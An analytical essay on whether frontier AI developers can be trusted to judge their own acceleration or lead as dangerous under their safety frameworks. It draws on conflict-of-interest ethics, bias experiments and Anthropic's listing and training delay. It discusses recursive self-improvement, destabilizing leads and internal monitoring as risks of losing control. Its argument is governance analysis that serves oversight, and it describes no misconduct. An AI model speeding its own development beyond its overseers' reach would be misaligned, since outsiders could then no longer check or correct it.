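# Conflicts of interest when an AI developer judges its own lead dangerous

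## What it means for a developer to judge its own lead dangerous

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They publish safety frameworks that set out which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when those capabilities appear. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The companies write these documents themselves and can revise them.

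Most of the dangers in the frameworks concern what somebody might do with a model, such as build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, but one arises inside the company. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a developer's progress could become too fast for anyone outside to keep up with or check. The company would have to announce this danger about itself, even though its revenue, share price and stated mission all depend on being ahead.

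### Measure, declare, act

Under a safety framework, a threshold is a capability level or rate of progress that requires the developer to act. The developer measures capability or progress, for instance by testing a model or tracking how quickly scores rise from one model to the next. If the results warrant it, the developer makes a declaration, a formal statement that the threshold has been met, and then takes the required action.

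OpenAI went through these steps in August 2026 with an upcoming model named Astra. The threshold concerned cybersecurity. As Fortune (2026) summarised it, a model is at the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. After tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra is at this level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then began to monitor every use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. The monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

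The declaration leaves more room for judgement than any other step. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, several AI safety experts told Fortune that a recent hack by OpenAI's models seemed to put those models at the Critical level already. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". The experts and the company were applying the same published definition, but only the company's reading of it could trigger the framework.

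### Why a fast lead can be dangerous

AI research automation means using AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. In its mild form, an engineer has a model write code and run experiments. The extreme form is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines as an AI system that develops its own successor without human intervention. Between the two, better models speed up research, which in turn produces better models. How strongly this loop compounds is uncertain, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments, and doubling a team's effort may not double its pace.

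Even if the resulting model is safe from thieves and does exactly what its owner asks, a fast lead could be dangerous, because an obedient model serves whoever commands it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" as one reason for concern, and lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as the fields where fast research might cause them. A company that does years of research in months may leave rivals too little time to catch up, and governments too little time to find out what it has, make rules and prepare defences. Its executives could end up with capabilities that no competitor or regulator can match. Anthropic allows for something like this when it recommends that, across the industry, controls on internal use at this level should bind everyone up to and including the chief executive. A destabilizing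 lead is one so large or fast-growing that it threatens the balance of power or leaves others no time to respond.

### Acceleration and lead

A developer has a lead when its best model, released or internal, is better than the best models of its rivals. Acceleration is measured against the developer's own past, so a developer can have either without the other, though people often confuse the two.

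On an imaginary scale of capability, Developer A gained 10 points last year and 20 this year, so its pace has doubled. It is still in second place, because its rival also gained 20 points this year and is 5 points ahead.

Developer C and its nearest rival have each gained 10 points a year for five years, and the rival is 20 points behind. Developer C is therefore two years ahead, though its progress has not accelerated.

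The worrying case is a developer that is both ahead and improving faster. Suppose two developers start level, and one gains 20 points a year while the other gains 10. After one year, the slower developer needs another year to reach the faster one's current level. After two years, it needs two more. The lead grows by a year every year, even though neither company's pace has changed.

Real measurements need the same care. The Indian Express reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure measures Anthropic's acceleration, not its lead over other developers. METR had studied only Anthropic, so the figure would be the same even if OpenAI had sped up more.

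A lead is harder to establish in one respect, because the developer has to know what its rivals have not made public. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, so a rival that looked only at Anthropic's public products would have misjudged Anthropic's position. Anthropic faces the same difficulty in judging its rivals, and admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether it is ahead in the sense its policy requires and will have to use its best judgement.

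### The thresholds of the three developers

An acceleration threshold is a set amount by which AI speeds up a developer's own AI progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a version, and each pairs it with a test of whether AI could do the researchers' work outright.

Anthropic's current wording took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider it met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

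- Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such contributions, over a stretch of at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
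- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold as progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Because the policy includes the word "expect", Anthropic can declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, as it did in November 2026 according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

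"Double" here means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Progress in AI multiplies, so doubling the rate squares the yearly factor. In Anthropic's illustration, a baseline year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing), for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain in one year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

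The test is how much faster AI progress has become, not how productive researchers feel. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April because its February wording, AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", could be read either way. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Measured progress had not quite doubled. Self-reported productivity figures probably overstate the gain, but even if the true figure were much lower, a productivity test would be far easier to pass than a progress test.

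OpenAI sets its top threshold for self-improvement, also called "Critical", considerably higher. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches it by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This faster pace must last for several months. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, a fivefold rate would mean a yearly gain of nine to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for a doubled rate. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines.

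*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes two objections to the wording. The first is that the red line triggers too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure assumes that "several months" means about seven; at three months it would be a year and a quarter. The second objection, which seems stronger, is that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, given a way to tell whether two such improvements are equivalent, or fixed the number of months. A company could therefore stay below such a line for a long time without saying anything false.

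Google DeepMind also sets two levels in the September 2025 version of its framework. A model reaches one when its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the other when it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

The three companies also differ in why they think speed is dangerous. Only Anthropic mentions the balance of power in its threshold. OpenAI describes its self-improvement category in terms of human control over AI systems. Google DeepMind comes closer to Anthropic, and has written of models that could speed up AI research to a potentially destabilizing degree. But Anthropic gives the balance of power only as a reason for its threshold and does not measure it. All three companies measure speed or automation, and none has a threshold that a lead by itself would cross.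 Developer C in the example above, two years ahead at a steady pace, would therefore cross none of their thresholds.

Crossing the threshold also has different consequences at different developers. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the Critical level until it could work out better controls, Fortune reported, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the company had yet to specify those controls. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the framework. Crossing Anthropic's threshold triggers a list of company plans, including comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' behaviour, but not a pause. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed only in certain circumstances, chiefly when it also has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". This is a lead-conditional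 clause, a promise of restraint that applies only if the developer judges itself to be ahead. It requires Anthropic to judge both its own speed and its competitors' positions.

### Who decides, and who can overrule

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and how development and release should proceed. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy.

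Two bodies oversee the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer: the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors and have no equity in the company. Both learn of the decision after the two officers have approved the report. Anthropic needs both bodies' explicit approval only when it justifies going ahead largely on grounds of marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what its rivals already cause. The board must also approve changes to the policy, but the same two officers propose them. The board can replace a chief executive who gets such a decision badly wrong, but that is a drastic remedy for a disagreement about a growth rate.

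Anthropic commits to a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it, so a finding of "not met" also removes the duty to have outsiders check that finding. The trustees can close this gap, since they may request an external review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic can also invite reviewers voluntarily, as it did with METR in 2026.

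OpenAI gives its board a clearer power to intervene. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board, which has a Safety and Security Committee for this purpose, can reverse the decision. But there have been few outside checks on this threshold. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only risk category without an external evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document OpenAI issued with that model. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review and approve the response when a model reaches one of the company's warning levels.

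At all three companies, the developer employs the people who make the declaration and most of those who see the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most of the research happens inside the frontier companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how fast progress is. A developer can carry on training and selling if it reports no dangerous lead, and if it does report one, it is also telling customers and investors that it is winning. Because the developer gains from the lead, its judgment may be unreliable whichever it reports.

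## What a conflict of interest is, and whether this is one

In professional ethics, the term "conflict of interest" describes a situation, though people often use it as an accusation. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the standard analysis for medicine in 1993. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* builds on his work and defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose of the judgement, such as a patient's health. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours for friends, and most of them are legitimate. A surgeon may want her fee, but it should not outweigh the patient's health when she decides whether to operate.

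*Conflict of Interest* quotes the philosopher Michael Davis's definition, on which someone has a conflict when an interest of theirs tends to interfere with the proper exercise of their judgement "in another's behalf". This requires both that somebody depends on the person to judge for them and that the person has a stake that makes their judgement less reliable. An AI developer clearly has a stake in its own lead, but it is less clear that anyone is entitled to depend on its judgement.

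A conflict of interest exists even if the judgement turns out to be right. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineer who is applying for a grant and whom a university wants on the committee that awards the grants. The engineer might favour their own proposal without noticing, or might try so hard to be fair that they rate the competing proposals too kindly. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis writes. Similarly, an AI developer could wrongly deny that its lead is dangerous, or declare a danger too early in order to look honest.

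Suppose a safety officer must decide whether AI has doubled her company's rate of progress, and the best estimate falls just short of double, as METR's did for Anthropic. She has a conflict of interest if she owns shares whose value depends on her answer, even before she looks at any figures. A conflict of interest is different from an error, such as calculating the baseline from the wrong years. It is also different from bias, which she shows if she keeps preferring whichever baseline gives the lower figure, whether or not she knows it. If she believes the rate has doubled and reports that it hasn't, she is acting in bad faith. She may also want to publish her evidence but worry that it would teach rivals to copy the method. The National Academies call this a conflict of obligation, because she has two duties that clash and neither clearly comes first.

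People accused of a conflict often answer that they are honest, or point to their record. The Ash Center's *Avoiding Conflict over Conflicts of Interest* reports that Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung reject the first answer because officials can deceive themselves about their own motives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a version of the second in a 2026 reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted. Amodei listed decisions that had lost Anthropic business, such as keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June. Such a record carries some weight, and the National Academies allow past behaviour as evidence of how likely undue influence is. But it cannot show that there is no conflict, and outsiders can rarely establish why a company made its decisions.

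### To whom a developer owes the judgement

A developer's executives have a duty to use their judgement on behalf of shareholders. Shareholders gain from a lead, so on this question their interests and the executives' largely coincide. Customers want a model that works and is safe to use, and they can often switch to another supplier if they don't get one. A destabilizing lead mainly threatens people who have no dealings with the company.

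Engineers have long had a duty to people in this position. Davis and Johnston explain in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* (2009) that the code of the main American society of professional engineers puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first. The most popular reading of "the public" is everyone who lacks the knowledge, power or opportunity to protect themselves fully from what engineers do. That describes people outside an AI developer well, since they cannot inspect an unreleased model. But the code binds engineers, and many AI researchers are not engineers in this sense, so it applies to them only by analogy.

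One could object that a private company owes the public no judgement of this kind. *Conflict of interest in government* (Fung and Thompson, 2024) derives an official's primary interest from the official's public role, and nobody appointed Anthropic or OpenAI to a public role. A carmaker that chooses a launch date to suit its profits is doing ordinary business. If AI developers are in the same position, their statements about their own leads are self-interested but involve no conflict of interest, and outsiders should discount them like any other advertising.

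The best reply is that developers took on the duty when they published safety frameworks. For Davis and Johnston, the main moral wrong that a conflict of interest threatens is the betrayal of justified reliance, more than the biased judgement itself. A company that names a danger, promises to watch for it and publishes its findings is inviting people to rely on it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, show how much of that reliance rests on the company's own opinion. They took sentences from early frameworks by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and added the words they thought were missing. They inserted "we believe" where Anthropic had written that a safety standard "is appropriate" for its current models, and "assessed as" where Google DeepMind had described measures for models "reaching" a dangerous level.

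If the duty comes from publishing a threshold, as this reply holds, a company can shrink the duty by rewriting the threshold. A company that never published one never had the duty, even though its lead could be just as dangerous. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to be careful about relying on a developer's declaration, but it is only part of what is worrying about an unchecked lead.

The law imposes some duties that don't depend on the company's goodwill. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the legal duty may be weakest inside the company, where this danger arises. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on internal deployments. According to Zvi, Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

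Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are ordinary corporations. The duty to balance these interests is weaker than a duty to put the public first, and members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty.

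The definition fits the three developers with acceleration thresholds, though it fits Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat better than Google DeepMind. The usual remedy, informed consent, does not fit their case. Davis lets a professional continue despite a less serious conflict if the client knows about it and agrees, but the public cannot agree in this way or hire a different judge. Davis and Johnston describe how the engineers' code handles the same problem when an engineer advises a public body. Because disclosure to the body does not protect the public, an engineer with a stake must stay out of the decision altogether. A developer cannot easily stay out, because it has the evidence.

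### When the stake is the mission

Most ethics rules concern money. The National Academies point out that money is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, but not necessarily more corrupting. Rules about money don't cover a founder who owns no shares but sincerely believes that the world is safer if her company leads.

Amodei has described such a belief as Anthropic's strategy. In his reply to Calvin, he called it a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry. He added that the forces behind this race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He may be right, but someone who holds this view starts from the premise that the company's lead makes people safer when they have to decide whether it has become dangerous.

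The founder could answer that she has no secondary interest, since public safety is all she cares about. On her account, leading and restraint are both duties to the public, and she faces a hard choice between them. Fung, in *What are conflicts of interest and what can be done about them?*, recalls a similar answer from Charles Wilson, who ran General Motors before becoming US defence secretary in the 1950s. Wilson told senators he had long thought that "what was good for our country was good for General Motors, and vice versa". He may well have meant it, but General Motors was a defence contractor, and a defence secretary has to notice when the company's interests differ from the country's. The founder is in the same position. Her company's lead is a means to public safety, and a declaration is supposed to settle whether it still serves that purpose.

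A harder objection is that if convictions count as interests, anyone with a strong opinion has a conflict and the term becomes useless. The Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* defines an interest as any "commitment, goal, or value", such as protecting the environment. By itself, that definition would make almost every ecologist conflicted about ecology. A narrower test is whether the verdict itself would help or harm something the person is attached to. Somebody who thinks fast AI progress is dangerous loses nothing merely because a particular company is found to be below its threshold, but the founder could lose her influence and the project to which she has given her career if her company is found to be above it. She therefore has a secondary interest even if all her beliefs are sincere.

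Selling shares does not remove this interest. The remedies Fung describes for public officials include divestment, blind trusts, disclosure and withdrawal from particular decisions. Anthropic recently made what Zvi calls a "5% stock contribution" to a public benefit fund, but giving stock away or putting it in a blind trust does not change what the company's leaders believe about its importance. Withdrawal would help only if somebody without the same attachment took over the decision, and people who joined a company for its mission would be poor replacements.

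### Why sincerity is not enough

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which 98 business students read the same 27 pages about a lawsuit over a road accident. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each student the role of plaintiff or defendant, put them in pairs, and asked them to predict how much a judge with the same file had awarded. The judge had awarded $30,560, and students earned a reward if their guess was close. Even so, in the 26 pairs that received no further help, the plaintiffs' predictions averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants'.

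The pairs then had half an hour to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes of delay. Of these 26 pairs, 35% failed to agree. The other 23 pairs had first written down the weaknesses in their own case. Their predictions differed by only $4,676, which is not distinguishable from zero in so small a group, and only 4% failed to agree. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

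Experience does not seem to remove self-serving bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, note that earlier research found that both lawyers and students tend to judge fairness in a self-serving way when they represent a client. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study that also found the bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They attribute it to people giving more weight to the evidence that suits them.

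Collman and colleagues argue that competition pushes AI developers to avoid honest risk assessments "in plausibly deniable ways", and that the gaps in the frameworks are no coincidence. The pressure is real, but we can't tell from a gap in a document why it is there. Selective evaluation could leave the same gaps if people who sincerely want to assess the risk look a little less hard at unwelcome evidence.

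Auditors are a closer comparison than litigants because, like a developer's assessors, they are supposed to be impartial. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman examined public statements and private judgements, and concluded that affiliation with an interested party easily influences people's judgements. In 2006, the same three researchers and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a theory of "moral seduction", which holds that auditors are often unaware of how much their conflicts have compromised them.

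A growth rate is more definite than a fair award for an injury. That probably helps technical staff judge it more fairly, but less than one would hope. In a 1954 experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a football game between their universities and counted the fouls. For each team, its opponents counted more fouls than its supporters did. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias can affect how scientists design experiments, which data and statistical methods they choose, and even how they read objective measurements. A finding on acceleration involves many such choices, including which benchmarks and baseline years to use and whether automation plausibly caused the speed-up. The National Academies observe that standard methods leave less room for improper influence, but the three developers with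 acceleration thresholds do not share a baseline.

Having a group make the judgement may also help, because discussion can correct mistakes that people make independently. It works less well when everyone owns the same shares and believes in the same mission, because they then have a common reason to lean the same way. None of these experiments followed a technical team through months of work, so they do not show how large the effect would be inside a developer, but they do give good reason to doubt that honesty protects staff from it.

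Babcock and colleagues' result also suggests an easy precaution: before reaching a finding, the staff could write down the best case for the opposite one. The technique comes from a classroom negotiation and may not work here, but it has a better record than asking people to be careful. Developers also cannot expect to learn from repeated mistakes, because threshold decisions are rare and there is no judge's award afterwards to show who was right.

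Disclosure is the other common precaution. CEBE's *Conflict of Interest* gives the standard advice, which is to avoid conflicts where possible, and otherwise to disclose them so that people can adjust, and to leave the decision to others if one can. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2005 that disclosure can make matters worse, because an adviser who has admitted to a stake may feel freer to exaggerate, and the listener may not know how much to discount the advice. A developer's readers include rivals and independent experts, who are harder to mislead than a single client. But even an expert who knows that Anthropic's staff own shares still needs the evidence to tell whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.3.

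### An officer, a trustee and a researcher

The National Academies judge the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm could be. Influence is more likely when the stake is large, the relationship is long and close, and the person has a lot of discretion. Harm is more serious when the consequences are widespread and the person is not accountable to anyone independent.

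A safety officer who has stock options and drafts the assessment of whether the company has crossed its acceleration threshold has a severe conflict by nearly all of these measures. The options may be worth more than her salary, she has worked there for years, and she chooses the baseline. Review by a chief executive with a larger holding adds little, since the National Academies want reviewers to have no conflicts of their own. If she sold the options, she would still have a career and friends at the company.

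A trustee without equity, such as a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, has a much milder conflict, if any. She may have accepted the role because she believes in the mission, and years of working with the company's leaders could influence her as affiliation influenced the people Moore and colleagues studied. But she has much less discretion over the finding, and unless the trustees ask for an outside review, they depend on evidence the company selected.

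A researcher who would resign rather than approve a report calling the lead safe is evidently willing to give up his pay, so money has little influence on him. He may have made up his mind before seeing the evidence, which would be a bias, but a fixed opinion is not a conflict of interest if nothing he values depends on the verdict. He does have a conflict if he has spent years warning the public about this company, because a finding of danger would vindicate him and recognition is a secondary interest. If he resigns, the colleagues who stay are the ones who were willing to approve the report, so the group becomes more favourable to the company even though none of them has changed their mind.

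## Which way money and mission push the judgement

A developer that declares its own lead dangerous may bring costs, delays or regulation on itself, so it has a reason to keep quiet. But the declaration also advertises the lead to investors and may persuade lawmakers to pass rules that are harder on rivals.

### Why silence can pay

One reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold. Under that policy, it had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, summarise Anthropic's argument that a higher threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

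Such an incentive matters most when the evidence could support either answer, as in a case Anthropic described when it announced the rewrite. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. An assessor could defend either "met" or "not met" on this evidence, and under the old policy "met" could be far more expensive.

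Anthropic says that it took the cautious side in these unclear cases and added the safeguards, which it activated in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. Its conduct therefore shows only what it does when the safeguards that follow a declaration are affordable. At higher levels, it might have needed protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND has called "currently not possible", so an honest declaration could have led to a pause of unknown length. There is no evidence that Anthropic ever withheld a declaration for this reason. The admission is believable, but Anthropic made it while arguing for the removal of an expensive commitment, so it was not entirely against the company's interest.

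Anthropic has less to lose from a declaration now that it has removed the pause. It should therefore find it easier to declare truthfully, but a declaration also does less to protect anyone. Williams and Freund came to accept this trade-off on balance, partly because they had never thought a real pause was likely.

A delay could still cost Anthropic money. The company warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Much of its spending would also continue through a delay. It has committed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October share registration document. Still,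 Anthropic could afford a short delay, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

Outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to hurry, because its founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The staff's own wealth may exert stronger pressure. The Week's *Anthropic*, a round-up of press comment, reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees are now millionaires. It also cites a former employee who said that many colleagues believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit, and so think it "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power". Money and mission both discourage an employee who believes this and owns many shares from concluding that the lead has become dangerous.

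### When stopping pays

An example with invented figures shows how far a company's interest can differ from society's. Suppose a company is worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in late November 2026. If it carries on, there is some chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company. A delay would remove that chance but cost $65 billion.

The company can lose at most its own value, $1.3 trillion. Stopping would cost it $65 billion, so stopping pays only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. If the catastrophe would cost society $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and stopping also costs society $65 billion, society gains from stopping at any chance above 0.065%.

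If the risk were 1%, the company's expected loss from carrying on would be $13 billion and society's would be $1 trillion. The company would rather take that risk than pay for the delay.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Each percentage is the chance of catastrophe above which stopping pays.

| Assumption changed | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.065% |
| The delay costs $8 billion | 0.6% | 0.008% |
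| The company is worth $2 trillion | 3.25% | 0.065% |
| Society would lose $10 trillion | 5% | 0.65% |
| The delay removes only a tenth of the risk | 50% | 0.65% |
| The delay costs society $650 billion in lost benefits | 5% | 0.65% |
| The company's leaders also count 1% of society's loss as their own | 2.8% | 0.065% |

A cheaper delay lowers both thresholds but doesn't change the ratio between them. A less effective delay doesn't change the ratio either. As long as the delay costs both sides the same, the ratio equals society's loss divided by the company's value, or about 77 here. The thresholds differ because the company would never have to pay for part of the damage. If the worst possible accident cost $1.3 trillion and the company bore all of it, the thresholds would be the same.

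The assumption about the cost of the delay is easy to dispute. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to unaudited figures in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), or about $8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic would not lose all of that in a six-week training delay, because it could keep selling its existing models, but it could lose much more if customers moved to a rival for good. Those customers would still have a model to use, so the delay would then cost society less than it cost Anthropic, and the gap would be wider than the table shows.

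The last row matters because executives would also be exposed to the harm. If they count even 1% of society's loss, the company's threshold falls from 5% to 2.8%, and if they count 10%, it falls to about 0.6%. Sincere concern narrows the gap quickly, but leaders who count a tenth of the harm would still accept nearly nine times as much risk as society should.

The company also makes its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance when there is no precedent, so executives who wanted to continue could sincerely settle on an estimate below their own threshold.

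All of this assumes that a delay hurts the company. If announcing a delay raised the company's value instead, executives would have a reason to announce one even when there was no danger.

### What the share price can show

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The shares sold at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to a price table in *Anthropic-Aktie: Amodei fordert ein KI-Tempolimit* (2026).

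Scripps News reported that Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading before settling at around $1.3 trillion. Those figures overstate the fall, because the share price dropped 13% from the opening to the first close. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) gives a value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.3 trillion at the first close, even though the share price rose 17% between the two. The higher valuations probably include shares that the lower ones leave out.

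On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. The Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) puts the gain in the company's value at $190 billion, for a total of $1.42 trillion. If the delay caused the rise, it added nearly three times as much to the company's value as the delay cost in the illustration above.

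However, a lot else happened that day. The Nasdaq index rose by 1.45% and Alphabet by 7.4%. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 10%. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also reports speculation that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations. *Anthropic-Aktie: Modell-Pause, Plus 16 Prozent* (2026) explains that the index provider MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy.

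The timing also suggests that the delay explains only part of the day's gain in the shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares were up by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. More than half of the day's gain came later. Investors usually react quickly to public news, so index buying or other news may explain much of the later rise, though some people may have needed time to read an essay of more than 4,000 words.

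A 16% move was also not unusual for this stock. The price rose by 24% between its low on 25 November and the close on 27 November, though no delay was announced in that time. Investors may have learned little about the delay on the 30th, because Anthropic had already disclosed in October that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, treats this as the same delay, but Anthropic has not confirmed that it is.

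The share price shows that the announcement did not set off a rush to sell, but not that investors rewarded restraint or that the delay cost them nothing. If the day's other news alone would have raised the shares by 20%, the delay cost shareholders about 4%. If the announcement did help, investors may have concluded that Anthropic was far ahead, that it would get on better with regulators, or that new laws would hold back its rivals. Only the first of these concerns the size of its lead.

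The people who gained had little chance to cash in that day, because early shareholders could not sell until a lock-up ended on 15 December. After that, up to 303 million more shares, worth about $32 billion at the 30 November price, could come onto the market. Insiders therefore had a strong interest in the share price during the two weeks before the lock-up ended, though this is not evidence that Amodei chose the date for that reason.

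### Selling the danger

The hype objection is that developers talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Quartz made a mild version of this objection when it wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei on the risks of AI "also reads as a positioning statement".

Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, made a harsher criticism the day before the listing. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he accused Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces". He wrote that they warn the public that self-improving AI could be uncontrollable, while privately pursuing it as fast as they can and boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage".

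The claim about investors is well supported, though much of the pitch was public. Zvi interprets the registration document to mean that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The institute also cites a leaked 2023 investor presentation that offered a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching".

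But Anthropic gave investors the warnings too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a statement in the same document that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Long lists of risks are a normal legal precaution, so the length of this one does not prove much. David Hsu, a business professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

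Zvi thought the document played the danger down quite a lot, and it mentioned existential risk only briefly. This counts against the hype objection, because a company using fear to sell shares would be expected to emphasize the danger in the document offering them. Tegmark's charge still holds in a different form, since Anthropic promoted to investors the speed of its progress, which its own policy treats as a danger.

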